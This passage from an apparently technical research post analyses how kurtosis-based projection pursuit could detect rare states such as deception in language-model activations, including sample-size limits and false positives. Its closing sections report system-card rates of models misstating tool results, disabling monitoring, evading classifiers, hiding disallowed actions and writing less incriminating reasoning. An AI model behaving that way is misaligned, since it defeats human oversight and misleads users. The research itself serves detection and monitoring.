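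They attribute this to images being strongly non-Gaussian. They measured the fourth moment of the patches along directions that FastICA had found, and divided it by the fourth moment along random directions. This ratio is 2 for a Laplace distribution hidden in Gaussian noise. It was higher for images, although the estimate settled slowly as the patches grew. By the estimate above, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of κ, so finding a direction with ten times the kurtosis takes a hundredth of the data. They ruled out skewness as the cause because FastICA with a symmetric contrast function cannot detect it. In one test, they hid a distribution that was clearly skewed but had zero excess kurtosis, and FastICA did not detect it.

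Images probably also help because they contain many non-Gaussian directions, so a random start will lie closer to some than to others. Among 768 perpendicular directions, the closest has a cosine of about 0.12 with a random start, compared with 0.036 for a typical one. With a million samples, the update moves towards the closest direction if that direction's excess kurtosis is above about 5. A direction at the typical cosine would need an excess kurtosis of about 50.

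If a language model's activations contain hundreds of strongly non-Gaussian features, FastICA will converge on some of them with a modest sample. Finding them is weak evidence that it could find one particular rare state, because the search is unlikely to start near that state's direction and the state's kurtosis may be small.

### When more moments match the Gaussian

The fourth moment is not always the first to differ from a Gaussian's. In the general problem, called non-Gaussian component analysis, d-dimensional data follow some distribution A along a hidden direction and are Gaussian in all the others. If A first differs from a Gaussian in its m-th moment, about d samples are enough in principle under mild conditions, but the known efficient methods for the general problem need about d^(m/2) (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024, *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component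 Analysis*).

For even m, the exponent is the number of coordinates multiplied together in each product. When m = 4, the method multiplies the coordinates of each activation in pairs, which gives d² new variables. The hidden direction changes the variances and covariances of these products, so a method like principal component analysis can find it. Such methods need roughly as many samples as there are variables, or about d² here. When m = 6, the method uses products of three coordinates and needs roughly d³ samples.

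A distribution can match many of a Gaussian's moments and still be visibly non-Gaussian. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) constructs one by cutting a small tail off a Gaussian and adjusting the density near the centre until the lower moments exactly match the original Gaussian's. A plot would show the missing tail, but skewness and excess kurtosis would both be zero.

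Rare states should seldom be this well hidden. A small group shifted to one side changes the third moment, so m = 3 and d^(m/2) is only about 21,000 for d = 768. If half the group is shifted each way, as in the two-sided version of the refusal example, m = 4. Further moments would match a Gaussian's exactly only by coincidence. Rare states are hard to find because the difference from a Gaussian can be tiny. The skewness in the running example is 0.021, but the rate d^(m/2) assumes a difference of fixed size.

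### How firm the limits are

Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm needs d^(m/2) samples. The evidence consists of theorems about broad families of algorithms.

One family is statistical-query algorithms, which never see individual data points. Instead, each query returns the average of a bounded function over the population, correct to within a set tolerance. Many common methods fit this description, including moment methods and local search. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) proved in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* that if A's first M moments match a Gaussian's, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an answer accurate to about d^(−M/4). An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so this accuracy takes roughly d^(M/2) samples. The proof shows that for almost any query, data with a randomly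 hidden direction gives nearly the same answer as a pure Gaussian, so the Gaussian answer can be returned every time and still be within the tolerance. Earlier versions of the theorem also required A to be fairly close to a Gaussian in a technical sense, but this one requires only the matching moments.

The 2024 sum-of-squares paper extends the limit to a family of convex optimisation methods that can be more powerful. Given noticeably fewer than d^(m/2) samples of pure Gaussian noise, these methods cannot rule out a hidden direction unless their running time grows faster than any polynomial in d.

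A more recent result shows that the exponent varies between families. In *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) studied tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data and compare it with a threshold. Earlier work on low-degree tests had covered only polynomials whose average value clearly separates the two cases. They proved that general threshold tests need at least about d^(M/4) samples. They also found a distribution for which a threshold test succeeds with about that many, where the older limits would suggest d^(M/2). The gap matters only when many moments match. For M = 2, the new bound is √d, below the d samples needed even in principle, so the theorem adds nothing about an ordinary rare group.

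*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives an efficient method that avoids these limits when the projections on the hidden direction v take only discrete values, such as whole numbers. In d dimensions, any d + 1 data points satisfy a linear relation, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. Their projections on v must satisfy the same relation. If those projections are whole numbers, an algorithm called LLL, which looks for short vectors in a grid, can recover them from the relation, and ordinary linear equations then give v. The method works however many moments of the projections match those of a Gaussian, and with 2d samples it also tolerates a little noise.

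However, the noise has to be exponentially small in d. For d = 768, 2^(−d) is about 10^(−231), whereas rounding errors in activations are usually larger than 10^(−8). The projections of a rare state also vary continuously from one token to the next. For both reasons, this method can't get around the d² barrier for language models.

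## Non-Gaussian directions that appear in pure noise

Suppose the activations came from a Gaussian distribution, so no direction was truly non-Gaussian. Along one direction chosen in advance, the excess kurtosis of a million activations would typically differ from zero by about 0.005. The largest value among 1,000 unrelated directions would be about 0.016. A search would find a much larger value because it adjusts the direction to fit the sample, and in d dimensions it has about d numbers to adjust. The direction it finds is spurious, meaning that its histogram looks non-Gaussian in this sample but would look Gaussian in a new one.

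### Fitting a histogram to noise

When the number of dimensions d is at least the number of activations n, we can choose a histogram first and then solve for a direction that produces it. We assign each activation a target value, for example −1 for half of them and 1 for the rest. We then need a vector whose inner product with each activation equals that activation's target. This gives n linear equations in d unknowns, which have a solution because d is at least n.

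But a direction must have length one. In Gaussian noise, the shortest solution has a squared length of about nM/(d − n), where M is the average squared target. If this is below one, we can add a component perpendicular to all the activations, which brings the length up to one without changing the projections. So for any histogram with M below about d/n − 1, some direction in the noise has projections that match it.

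Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied what else Gaussian noise can imitate as n and d grow together. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, summarise the results by the limit of d/n:

- If d/n goes to infinity, some direction matches any histogram whatsoever.
- If d/n settles at a constant above 1, some direction matches any histogram with M below d/n − 1, and no direction matches one with M above (√(d/n) + 1)².
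- If d/n settles at a constant below 1, some direction can still give a small share of the activations a histogram of our choosing, while the rest stay Gaussian.
- If d/n goes to zero, every direction gives a Gaussian histogram.

A million activations from GPT-2 Small have d/n = 0.00077, which is close to the last case, but the theorem is too coarse to make a search for rare states safe. It measures closeness by the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and a state that occupies one token in ten thousand changes its curve by at most 0.0001. For d/n below 1, Bickel and colleagues allow a gap of a constant times √((d/n) log(n/d)), which is about 0.07 times that constant here. A histogram can therefore count as Gaussian by this standard wherever a hundred of its million activations lie.

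The case of d/n below 1 produces imitation rare states. We solve the same equations, but set targets for only k activations and let the others fall where they may. To place all k at Δ, the shortest solution has a squared length of about kΔ²/(d − k), which is at most one when

k ≤ d/(Δ² + 1).

With d = 768 and Δ = 6, this gives k = 20. So in pure noise, any 20 randomly chosen activations all lie six standard deviations above the mean along some direction. A search can do better by choosing which activations to use. Anyone who read the 20 corresponding passages would be looking for a common theme in unrelated texts.

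Bickel and colleagues found that when pure noise is projected onto any direction that uses only a few of the d coordinates, the histogram is Gaussian in the limit, even when d/n is constant. This would help if rare states lay along a few raw coordinates of the activation, but superposition probably spreads them over many.

### Aiming at one activation

A search for maximum kurtosis can return an even simpler false positive, the direction w = x₁/|x₁|, which points at a single activation x₁. Auddy and Yuan's d² limit comes from this kind of false positive.

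The squared length of x₁ is the sum of d squared standard Gaussian values, so it is close to d. The projection of x₁ on w is its own length, about √d. The other n − 1 activations have nothing to do with w, so their projections follow a standard Gaussian, whose fourth powers average 3. Over the whole sample, the average fourth power is about 3 + d²/n and the variance is about 1 + d/n. Therefore

κ ≈ (3 + d²/n)/(1 + d/n)² − 3 ≈ d²/n.

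With d = 2,304 (the width of Gemma 2 2B) and n = 1,000,000, the excess kurtosis is about 5.3. With d = 768 and the same n, it is about 0.59, still more than four times the rare state's excess kurtosis of 0.13 in the running example.

This leading-order calculation assumes a Gaussian background and ignores small terms of order d/n and differences in length between activations. A search would favor the longest activation, which may be enormous in a real model. The table gives the figures for Gaussian noise.

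| One million noise activations | d = 768 | d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of one targeted activation, in standard deviations | 28 | 48 |
| Excess kurtosis from targeting a typical activation | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| Excess kurtosis from targeting the longest activation | 0.93 | 6.9 |
| Random activations that some direction lines up at 6 standard deviations | 20 | 62 |

Part of the result holds without any Gaussian assumption. If we whiten n activations of dimension d with their own sample covariance, their squared lengths average d, so at least one activation has a squared length of d or more. Along the direction of that activation, the variance is one and the average fourth power is at least d²/n, so the excess kurtosis is at least d²/n − 3. Whatever the model represents, a million activations with d = 2,304 therefore have a direction with an excess kurtosis of at least 2.3.

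A direction chosen to make k activations outliers, rather than one, puts each only about √(d/k) standard deviations out, and the kurtosis falls to roughly d²/(kn). This is why a search for maximum kurtosis tends to find directions with a single outlier. Grozavescu and Girolami proved a bound with the same d²/n growth, and it accounts for the kurtosis of 88 that they measured in 256 dimensions.

They clip extreme projections before computing the score. For a million activations, the clipping level is about 10.5 standard deviations if we set the scale constant in their formula to one. A single activation then adds only 0.012 to the excess kurtosis, and a state at six standard deviations is unaffected. But clipping does not remove small false groups. By the formula for k, some direction can place 6 activations at the clipping level when d = 768, which gives a score of about 0.07, and 20 when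 d = 2,304, which gives about 0.23. Dropping the ten most extreme activations would only halve the score of the group of 20.

Changing the contrast function helps less than one might hope. Under log-cosh, a single point 46 standard deviations out scores as high as the rare state. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction aimed at a typical activation puts that activation 48 standard deviations out, which is enough to score higher than the rare state.

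### How far from Gaussian noise can look

Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, proved a limit on all these false finds. They measured how far a histogram is from a Gaussian by the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square gap between the sorted projections and an equally large, sorted ideal Gaussian sample, paired in order. If n and d grow in a fixed proportion, the largest distance that any direction reaches in pure noise is exactly √(d/n). For a million activations, this is 0.028 with d = 768 and 0.048 with d = 2,304.

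The direction of greatest sample variance reaches the limit. Its histogram is still Gaussian, but 1 + √(d/n) times as wide as it should be. Whitening would remove this extra width, so the limit is probably looser than necessary for whitened data. Even so, the rare state in the running example is only about 0.02 from a Gaussian in Wasserstein distance, so that distance alone cannot show that such a state is real.

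Pure noise cannot produce some projected distributions, however close they are to a Gaussian. Montanari and Zhou proved that when n is larger than d by a fixed factor, projections of noise cannot concentrate on a set of separate values, as a Gaussian rounded to the nearest tenth does. A projection made of distinct spikes would therefore be good evidence of real structure.

*Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) described the histograms that one family of iterative algorithms can produce from noise. Huang and colleagues then did the same for every algorithm whose output changes at most in proportion to a change in the data. This class includes many gradient-based searches.

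The answer is simplest when only the size of each projection matters, not its sign. Each projection can then be treated as the end point of a random walk with many tiny steps. If all steps have the standard size, the end points follow a Gaussian. The algorithm can make steps larger or smaller depending on the walk so far, but the squared change in relative step size, averaged over all walks, must never exceed d/n. An algorithm in the class can produce a given histogram of sizes if and only if some rule for adjusting the steps within this limit produces it, at least approximately.

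For d = 768 and a million activations, a rule that changes every step equally can change each one by at most 2.8 per cent. A rule can instead make the steps 3.8 times as large in one walk out of 10,000 and leave the other walks unchanged. This suggests that an ordinary search can find a direction in pure noise along which 100 of the million activations have a standard deviation of 3.8. That figure is approximate because the theorem describes a limit in which n and d grow together.

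With enough data, strong non-Gaussian structure in a sample reflects real structure in the population. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023) proved this for data without heavy tails in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*. If the number of dimensions d is small enough relative to the number of samples n, the sample's Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian matches the population's in all directions at once, to within a chosen tolerance plus a constant times n^(−1/4). For a million activations, n^(−1/4) is 0.032, so unless the constant is small, the guarantee is too coarse to confirm a state at a distance of 0.02. Mukherjee and colleagues also leave open how to search for the best direction efficiently.

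### False minima and the size of the search space

Grozavescu and Girolami studied false positives in a search for directions with low kurtosis, using data with two groups of equal size. In their model, a hidden variable belongs to one of the two groups, a known linear map turns it into d measurements, and Gaussian noise is added. The groups differ only within an r-dimensional subspace determined by the map. The other m = d − r dimensions contain only noise.

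If m is at least n − 1 and n is even, the search fails completely. However the data points are split into two equal halves, some noise direction projects one half to +1 and the other to −1. This is possible because projections of centred data must sum to zero, which leaves n − 1 free values, and n − 1 noise dimensions are enough to match them. The resulting direction has an excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible, though its true value is zero. If r is at most n − 2, then with probability one no direction in the informative subspace reaches −2, so a perfect minimiser always selects noise. *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* (Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) recounts a related result of Pires and Branco that once d reaches n − 1, projection can produce any two-dimensional arrangement of the points, up to shifting, stretching and slanting.

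Samples of activations are usually much larger than d, but false minima appear long before n falls to d. Grozavescu and Girolami ran searches on pure noise with 4 to 252 dimensions and 400 to 25,600 data points. The lowest excess kurtosis they found was about

−6.36√(m/n).

The fit excludes 69 of the 224 measurements because they were too close to the floor of −2. The proof guarantees only a much shallower minimum, since it covers m fixed perpendicular directions but not mixtures of them. A logarithmic form also fitted the data almost as well as growth with √m, so the data do not establish which is correct.

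A false minimum beats the true direction when its excess kurtosis is more negative. In the researchers' main simulations, the true direction had an excess kurtosis of −0.23, so by the formula the search needs about 770 data points per noise dimension. This kind of boundary predicted failure well. The researchers found a false direction that beat the true one in all 104 runs below the boundary, and in none of the runs with more than twice as many data points per noise dimension as the boundary requires.

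Extending the formula to 768 dimensions and a million activations gives a depth of 0.18. Sampling errors in kurtosis are roughly symmetric in a large sample, so a search for maximum kurtosis should also find false peaks of similar height. Unlike a peak caused by a single activation, these can come from small deviations in many activations, so clipping or dropping extreme values would not help much.

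Restricting the search to the informative subspace removes the noise dimensions. This loses nothing, because noise only dilutes kurtosis and the best direction already lies in the subspace. The largest error in sample kurtosis over all searched directions grew nearly in proportion to d in the full search but did not change with d in the restricted search. Grozavescu and Girolami proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors and other constants, a sample size proportional to the number of searched dimensions divided by κ² is enough to find the direction.

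These results apply only partly to rare states. Grozavescu and Girolami minimise kurtosis and use groups of equal size, whereas finding a rare state requires maximising it. Dilution affects positive kurtosis in the same way, but kurtosis has no upper limit to match its lower limit of −2. We also do not know which dimensions matter in a language model.

### Could principal components supply the subspace?

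When the subspace is unknown, one can estimate it from the directions of greatest variance and search there. Grozavescu and Girolami compared this approach with a kurtosis search that was given the true subspace. The comparison favours the kurtosis search because it did not have to estimate the subspace. For each method, they found the smallest gain at which it located its target to within 15 degrees. Gain here is the strength with which the map transmits the difference between the groups.

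At small gains, the difference between the groups adds variance in proportion to the square of the gain and kurtosis in proportion to its fourth power. The predicted threshold is therefore proportional to (d/n)^(1/4) for principal components and to (s/n)^(1/8) for kurtosis, where s is the number of dimensions searched. For fixed s, the ratio of the kurtosis threshold to the principal-component threshold should grow as (n/d²)^(1/8), so more data lowers the principal-component threshold faster.

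The measured exponent was 0.156, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.118 to 0.174, which includes the predicted 0.125. Kurtosis needed 0.42 times as much gain as principal components with 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 data points, and 2.26 times as much with 32 dimensions and 262,144 points.

The kurtosis threshold grew faster with the number of searched dimensions than predicted. Between 2 and 32 dimensions, the fitted exponent was 0.325 instead of 0.125, though a logarithm or a straight line fitted about equally well. There is also no general rule for which method to use. The two methods performed equally well at n = 0.60d² with the 15-degree criterion, at 1.20d² with 10 degrees and at 0.30d² with 20 degrees. When the target was also the direction of greatest variance, they performed equally well at 0.006d². The scaling largely disappeared when performance was measured by classification error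 instead of angle, because even the best classifier does little better than chance when the signal is weak.

Principal components also have a more basic problem with rare states. Against noise of equal variance in every direction, a principal component lines up with a signal only if the signal's extra variance exceeds about √(d/n), which is 0.028 for d = 768 and a million activations. The state in the running example adds only εΔ² = 0.0036, well below this threshold. Grozavescu and Girolami whitened with the covariance of the noise alone, which preserved the signal's extra variance, but in a language model nobody knows the noise covariance separately. Whitening with the full covariance removes the extra variance, and without whitening, common features with large variance dominate the first components.

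### Checking a candidate direction

Held-out kurtosis is the check that needs the least compute. The researcher fixes the direction and the whitening, then computes the score on activations that the search did not use. A false direction scores near zero. A million new activations are more than enough to confirm the running example's score of 0.13, but a sample of 10,000 contains one rare activation on average and none about 37 per cent of the time. Holding out whole documents is safer than holding out individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens share context and a repeated phrase could otherwise end up in both samples.

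When a candidate direction fails a check, the candidate is false, but the data may still contain a rare state. Grozavescu and Girolami showed this by adding up to 240 coordinates of pure noise to a 16-dimensional problem. The extra coordinates did not change how well an ideal classifier could separate the groups, but the full search returned directions nearly perpendicular to the true one, with held-out kurtosis near zero. With 800 validation points, a false candidate could score better than the true direction by chance. With 12,800, the true direction scored higher, but it was never among the candidates the search returned. Doubling the data improved the restricted search but had little effect on the full one.

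Another check is to run the same search on artificial Gaussian data with the same n and d, keeping the contrast function, number of starts and stopping rule fixed. Repeating this gives the range of top scores that noise alone produces when many directions are searched. A candidate needs other evidence if its score falls within that range. Even a score well above it, which is unlikely to come from Gaussian noise, may reflect the unequal lengths and heavy tails of real activations rather than a rare state. A stricter comparison uses artificial points with random directions and the lengths of real activations.

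The comparison has to match the geometry of the data as well as its size. Grozavescu and Girolami ran 40 searches without any signal and measured how close each came to the target by chance. In the standard version, the closest 5 per cent came within about 24 degrees. When they made the hidden variable ten times as spread out in every direction except the target's, the closest 5 per cent came within about 4 degrees. A 15-degree cutoff would therefore be strict in the standard version but nearly meaningless in the spread-out one.

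Refitting on a new sample tests whether the search finds the same direction again. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 between separate fits is very unlikely to arise by chance. Directions that point at individual activations fail this test because the new sample contains different activations. However, the search can also miss a real direction the second time, because its result depends on its random start. Starting the second search from the first result reduces this problem, though two fits to a weak state can still differ considerably.

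Shrinking the search space changes which directions the search proposes, whereas these checks only act on them afterward. With a million activations, going from 768 dimensions to 100 lowers d²/n from 0.59 to 0.01. One way to shrink the space is to use structure in the data. Radojicic and colleagues treat each observation as a matrix and combine one direction for its rows with another for its columns. For a brain-scan slice of 64 by 64 pixels, this leaves 126 numbers to fit instead of 4,095. Activations of one token at several layers also form a matrix, but a rare state may not fit this restricted form.

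For a specific safety question, researchers could search only combinations of directions they already know. In the refusal example, the direction that scored 8.2 lies in the plane spanned by "harm recognised" and "refuse". A false find in that plane, in a million Gaussian activations, would score less than 0.01. Such a search can find a broken relationship between known features, but it will miss a state that lies outside the plane.

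## How rarity limits detection

As a state becomes rarer, its kurtosis falls if each occurrence stays at the same distance from the ordinary activations. If the state instead keeps the same share of the variance, each occurrence has to lie further out, so the kurtosis rises.

For a rare state, the mixture formula gives κ ≈ εΔ⁴, and the state's share of the variance is s ≈ εΔ², so κ ≈ s²/ε. As the state becomes rarer, κ therefore rises if s stays fixed and falls if Δ stays fixed. In the running example, s is 0.36 per cent and κ is 0.13. If the state becomes ten times rarer and s stays the same, Δ has to grow to 19, and κ rises to 1.3. If Δ stays at 6 instead, κ falls to 0.013.

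For a given state in a given model, Δ stays roughly fixed, because adding ordinary text to the sample makes the state rarer without moving its activations. Across different states, Δ could be larger for rarer ones if the model represents its rarest features with larger values, but only measurement can show whether it does.

### When occurrences grow as they thin out

*Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (Mao and Wein, 2021) studies the favourable case. In its main example, the activations are Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that direction, a fraction ε of the projections come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/ε, and the rest are exactly zero. The variance along that direction is therefore one for any ε, and the excess kurtosis κ is 3/ε − 3. If the rare state occurs at one token in ten thousand, its projection is typically about 100 standard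 deviations from zero, and κ is about 30,000.

To see their approach, put the n activations in the rows of a table with d columns. Each direction mixes the columns into a single list of n projections, and the hidden direction gives a list that is almost all zeros. The task is to find that list among all possible mixtures. Mao and Wein start from the matrix

M = average of (|x|² − (d − 1)) x xᵀ − 3I,

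where x xᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of an activation's coordinates and I is the identity matrix. Activations in the rare state are longer than the rest, so the factor in brackets gives them more weight. With unlimited data, M equals κ along the hidden direction and zero along every direction perpendicular to it. Its leading eigenvector is therefore the hidden direction, and with enough samples it comes close. For d = 768, M has 590,000 entries, against 350 billion in the fourth-moment table that Auddy and Yuan's method needs.

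Mao and Wein proved that this works when dε is well below √n (ignoring powers of log n) and n is well above d. The method therefore needs more than about (dε)² activations, so making the state ten times rarer cuts that number a hundredfold. When dε is well above √n, they proved that no low-degree polynomial of the data can reliably distinguish it from pure noise, and that a large class of eigenvalue methods also fails. They conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds in this range. The theorem is about detecting that a hidden direction exists, but they also showed how to turn any method that finds the direction into a detector, so finding it is at least as hard.

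Their method is a slight variant of one in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues, 2016). That paper proposed a similar matrix and showed that it works for d up to about √n, with a running time nearly proportional to the size of the data. The 2016 guarantee did not improve as the state became rarer. The table below lists the sample sizes implied by the conditions for several methods, leaving out constants and logarithms.

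| Method | Activations needed | At d = 2,304 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating minimisation | d⁴ | 28 trillion |
| Hopkins and colleagues | d² | 5.3 million |
| Sum-of-squares optimisation | d²ε | 530,000 |
| Mao and Wein | d²ε², or d if that is larger | 53,000 |
| Linear programming | d | fails, because ε must be below about 1/√d |

When ε is well below 1/√d, which is about 2 per cent for d = 2,304, simply picking out the longest activations is enough to find the state. The squared length of a Gaussian activation is about d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and an occurrence of the state adds about 1/ε. If the state occurs on one token in ten thousand, each occurrence adds about 10,000 to a squared length that is normally about 2,304, with a standard deviation of 68. This method finds the enormous activations that language models produce on a few tokens, without projection pursuit.

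In the running example, points in the rare state are hardly longer than other points. The state adds Δ² = 36 to their squared length, which already has a standard deviation of about 39 when d = 768.

Mao and Wein also considered two-sided states, whose occurrences all have the same size but random signs. For these, κ = 1/ε − 3, which is zero at ε = 1/3, so the blind point is at a third of the data instead of 21 per cent. They cite a later method that works even at the blind point by using sixth moments, but it needs about d³ activations.

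### A fixed shift against a one-point false find

If Δ is fixed, a rare state has to compete with the directions that look non-Gaussian by chance. A direction aimed at one typical activation has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n. The rare state has about εΔ⁴, which is kΔ⁴/n. The state therefore scores higher when

kΔ⁴ > d², or equivalently Δ > √d / k^(1/4).

The sample size n cancels out, so rarity affects detection only through the number of rare activations in the sample. Because of the fourth root, detection depends much less on their number than on their distance. With d = 2,304, a state needs a Δ of about 15 to be detected from 100 examples and about 8.5 from 1,000.

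This is an unpublished leading-order calculation. It assumes that the ordinary activations are Gaussian and independent, that n is much larger than both d and kΔ², and that all the rare activations share the same shift. It also compares the state with a false find aimed at an activation of typical length. Using the longest activation in a sample of a million instead would raise the requirement from 15 to about 16, and using a real model's longest activations would raise it much further.

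The condition applies to raw kurtosis, and clipping extreme projections loosens it considerably. The main obstacle is then probably the broad false peaks, which clipping does not remove. If Grozavescu and Girolami's fitted formula for false minima also describes peaks, and still holds in 2,304 dimensions, the peaks reach a height of about 6.36√(d/n), or 0.31 for a million activations. A state with 100 members exceeds that height once Δ is above about 7.4. Under this formula, n no longer cancels, because kΔ⁴ has to exceed 6.36√(dn), so adding ordinary activations without any new rare ones makes the state harder to find.

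A search may never reach the state's peak, even if that peak is the highest. In the running example, where d = 768, FastICA needs about 160 billion activations to make progress from a random start towards the state, according to the earlier estimate of 6d³/κ².

Mao and Wein's matrix looks much better here. It weights activations by their total length rather than their projection, so a single activation of typical length has little influence on it. Sampling noise in M hides any direction whose κ is below about 1.4d/√n. (This is again a rough calculation, which treats the noise as a random symmetric matrix.) The method therefore needs about 2d²/κ² activations, or 70 million for the running example, of which 7,000 would be in the rare state. This is feasible because a computer can add up M one activation at a time.

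But the estimate depends on everything else being Gaussian. If the activations are made up of many independent features, each one contributes its own kurtosis to M, and the leading eigenvector points toward the feature with the most. A single activation vector with an extremely large norm would also dominate M.

### The same state with labels

Suppose someone had labelled the k rare activations. The simplest way to use the labels is to subtract the average of the ordinary activations from the average of the rare ones. The result is a vector of length Δ in the right direction, plus sampling error. Each of the d coordinates has an error with variance of about 1/k, so the error vector has length √(d/k). The estimate is mostly signal when

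Δ > √(d/k).

With 100 examples and d = 2,304, the smallest Δ is 4.8, compared with 15 for the unlabelled search. At Δ = 4.8, the estimated direction is 45 degrees from the true one, and this error shrinks quickly as Δ increases. The table gives the smallest Δ for each approach, using raw kurtosis for the search.

| Examples k | d = 768, search | d = 768, labels | d = 2,304, search | d = 2,304, labels | d = 8,192, search | d = 8,192, labels |
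|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 15 | 4.8 | 29 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

For a given Δ and d, the unlabelled search needs the square of the number of examples that the labelled method needs. Solving each condition for k gives d/Δ² examples with labels and (d/Δ²)² without. If the labelled method needs 100 examples, the unlabelled search therefore needs 10,000. For Δ = 6 and d = 2,304, the numbers are 64 with labels and 4,096 without. In the running example, with 100 labelled activations and d = 768, the difference of averages is within about 25 degrees of the true direction.

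Real labels contain mistakes. According to the think tank AEI's summary of OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, 81 per cent of the responses flagged by OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning are deceptive, and the monitor catches 84 per cent of all deceptive responses. If the wrongly flagged responses are ordinary, the difference between the averages shrinks to 0.81Δ. The Δ required for 100 examples then rises from 4.8 to 5.9, still far below 15.

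Only someone who already knows what to label can make this comparison. It also does not test whether the resulting direction would work on other examples of deception.

### How often the behaviour occurs

Companies have begun to publish how often their models misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had another model grade the last response in each of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain 247 times and misstated or invented the results of its tools 207 times. It failed to refuse much less often, complying with requests about violent wrongdoing 15.9 times and non-violent wrongdoing 11.4 times.

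OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a coding-agent simulation built from the company's internal traffic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns, or 0.063 per cent, for actions that a user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or extracting a credential without permission. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 such flags on the same tasks.

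Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get round classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. Anthropic's April 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that earlier versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions during internal testing. Anthropic found no cases of long-horizon strategic deception in Claude Mythos 5.1. A search cannot find a state that never occurs in the sample, and a monitor might also have missed some cases.

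These are rates per response, while a search over activations depends on the rate per token. The conversion depends on how long the state lasts, which nobody knows in advance. If the state lasts for the whole response, the two rates are equal. The table assumes a response has 1,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and the state lasts for 20 of them.

| Behaviour | Rate per response | Rate per token | Responses for 100 cases |
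|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty (GPT-5.4) | 0.25% | 1 in 20,000 | 41,000 |
| Misstating tool results (GPT-5.4) | 0.21% | 1 in 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Severe unauthorised action (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.063% | 1 in 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing (GPT-5.4) | 0.016% | 1 in 310,000 | 630,000 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing (GPT-5.4) | 0.011% | 1 in 440,000 | 880,000 |
| Circumvention attempts (Claude Opus 5) | under 0.01% | under 1 in 500,000 | over 1 million |
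| Disallowed action, then concealment (Mythos Preview) | under 0.001% | under 1 in 5 million | over 10 million |

The rows are only roughly comparable because a "response" can be a chat turn, a coding task or an agent's whole interaction. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens, which would make their rates per token even lower.

On these assumptions, the state in the running example, which occurs on one token in ten thousand, appears in 0.5 per cent of responses, about twice the rate of the most common behaviour in the table. The example is therefore optimistic unless the state lasts for most of the response. A million consecutive tokens come from only 1,000 responses, and there is an 85 per cent chance that none of those responses helps with violent wrongdoing.

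Counting neighbouring tokens separately also overstates the number of rare examples. Twenty activations from the same deceptive response share a topic and wording, so they provide less evidence than twenty independent examples. If the response is about tax law, a direction could separate its activations from everything else because of the topic rather than the deception.

Keeping a single activation from each response, such as the one at the last token, can avoid this problem. The rate per token then equals the rate per response, as long as the state is still present at that point. For Δ = 6 and d = 2,304, a raw kurtosis search needs 4,096 examples of the state to score higher than a one-point false find. Collecting that many takes about 2 million responses for misstated tool results and 26 million for violent wrongdoing. A large AI company has that many conversations, but an outside researcher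 usually does not.

Even a company's records may contain too few examples of the most serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan found four, all of which the company already knew about. With k = 4 and d = 2,304, an unlabelled search would need a Δ of about 34, and the labelled difference of averages would need 24. Each incident contains many tokens, but the four incidents provide only four different contexts to learn from.

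Reading the responses can work with far fewer cases than searching activations. Williams and colleagues used a model to search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They assumed that this audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, which in 700,000 conversations corresponds to a rate of about 0.003 per cent. That assumption is generous, but they did show that an audit of simulated responses would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. With ten examples and d = 2,304, an unlabelled search of activations would need a Δ of 27. So I expect such a search to be worth doing mainly for states that leave little trace in the text.

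OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which suggests that such states may become more common.

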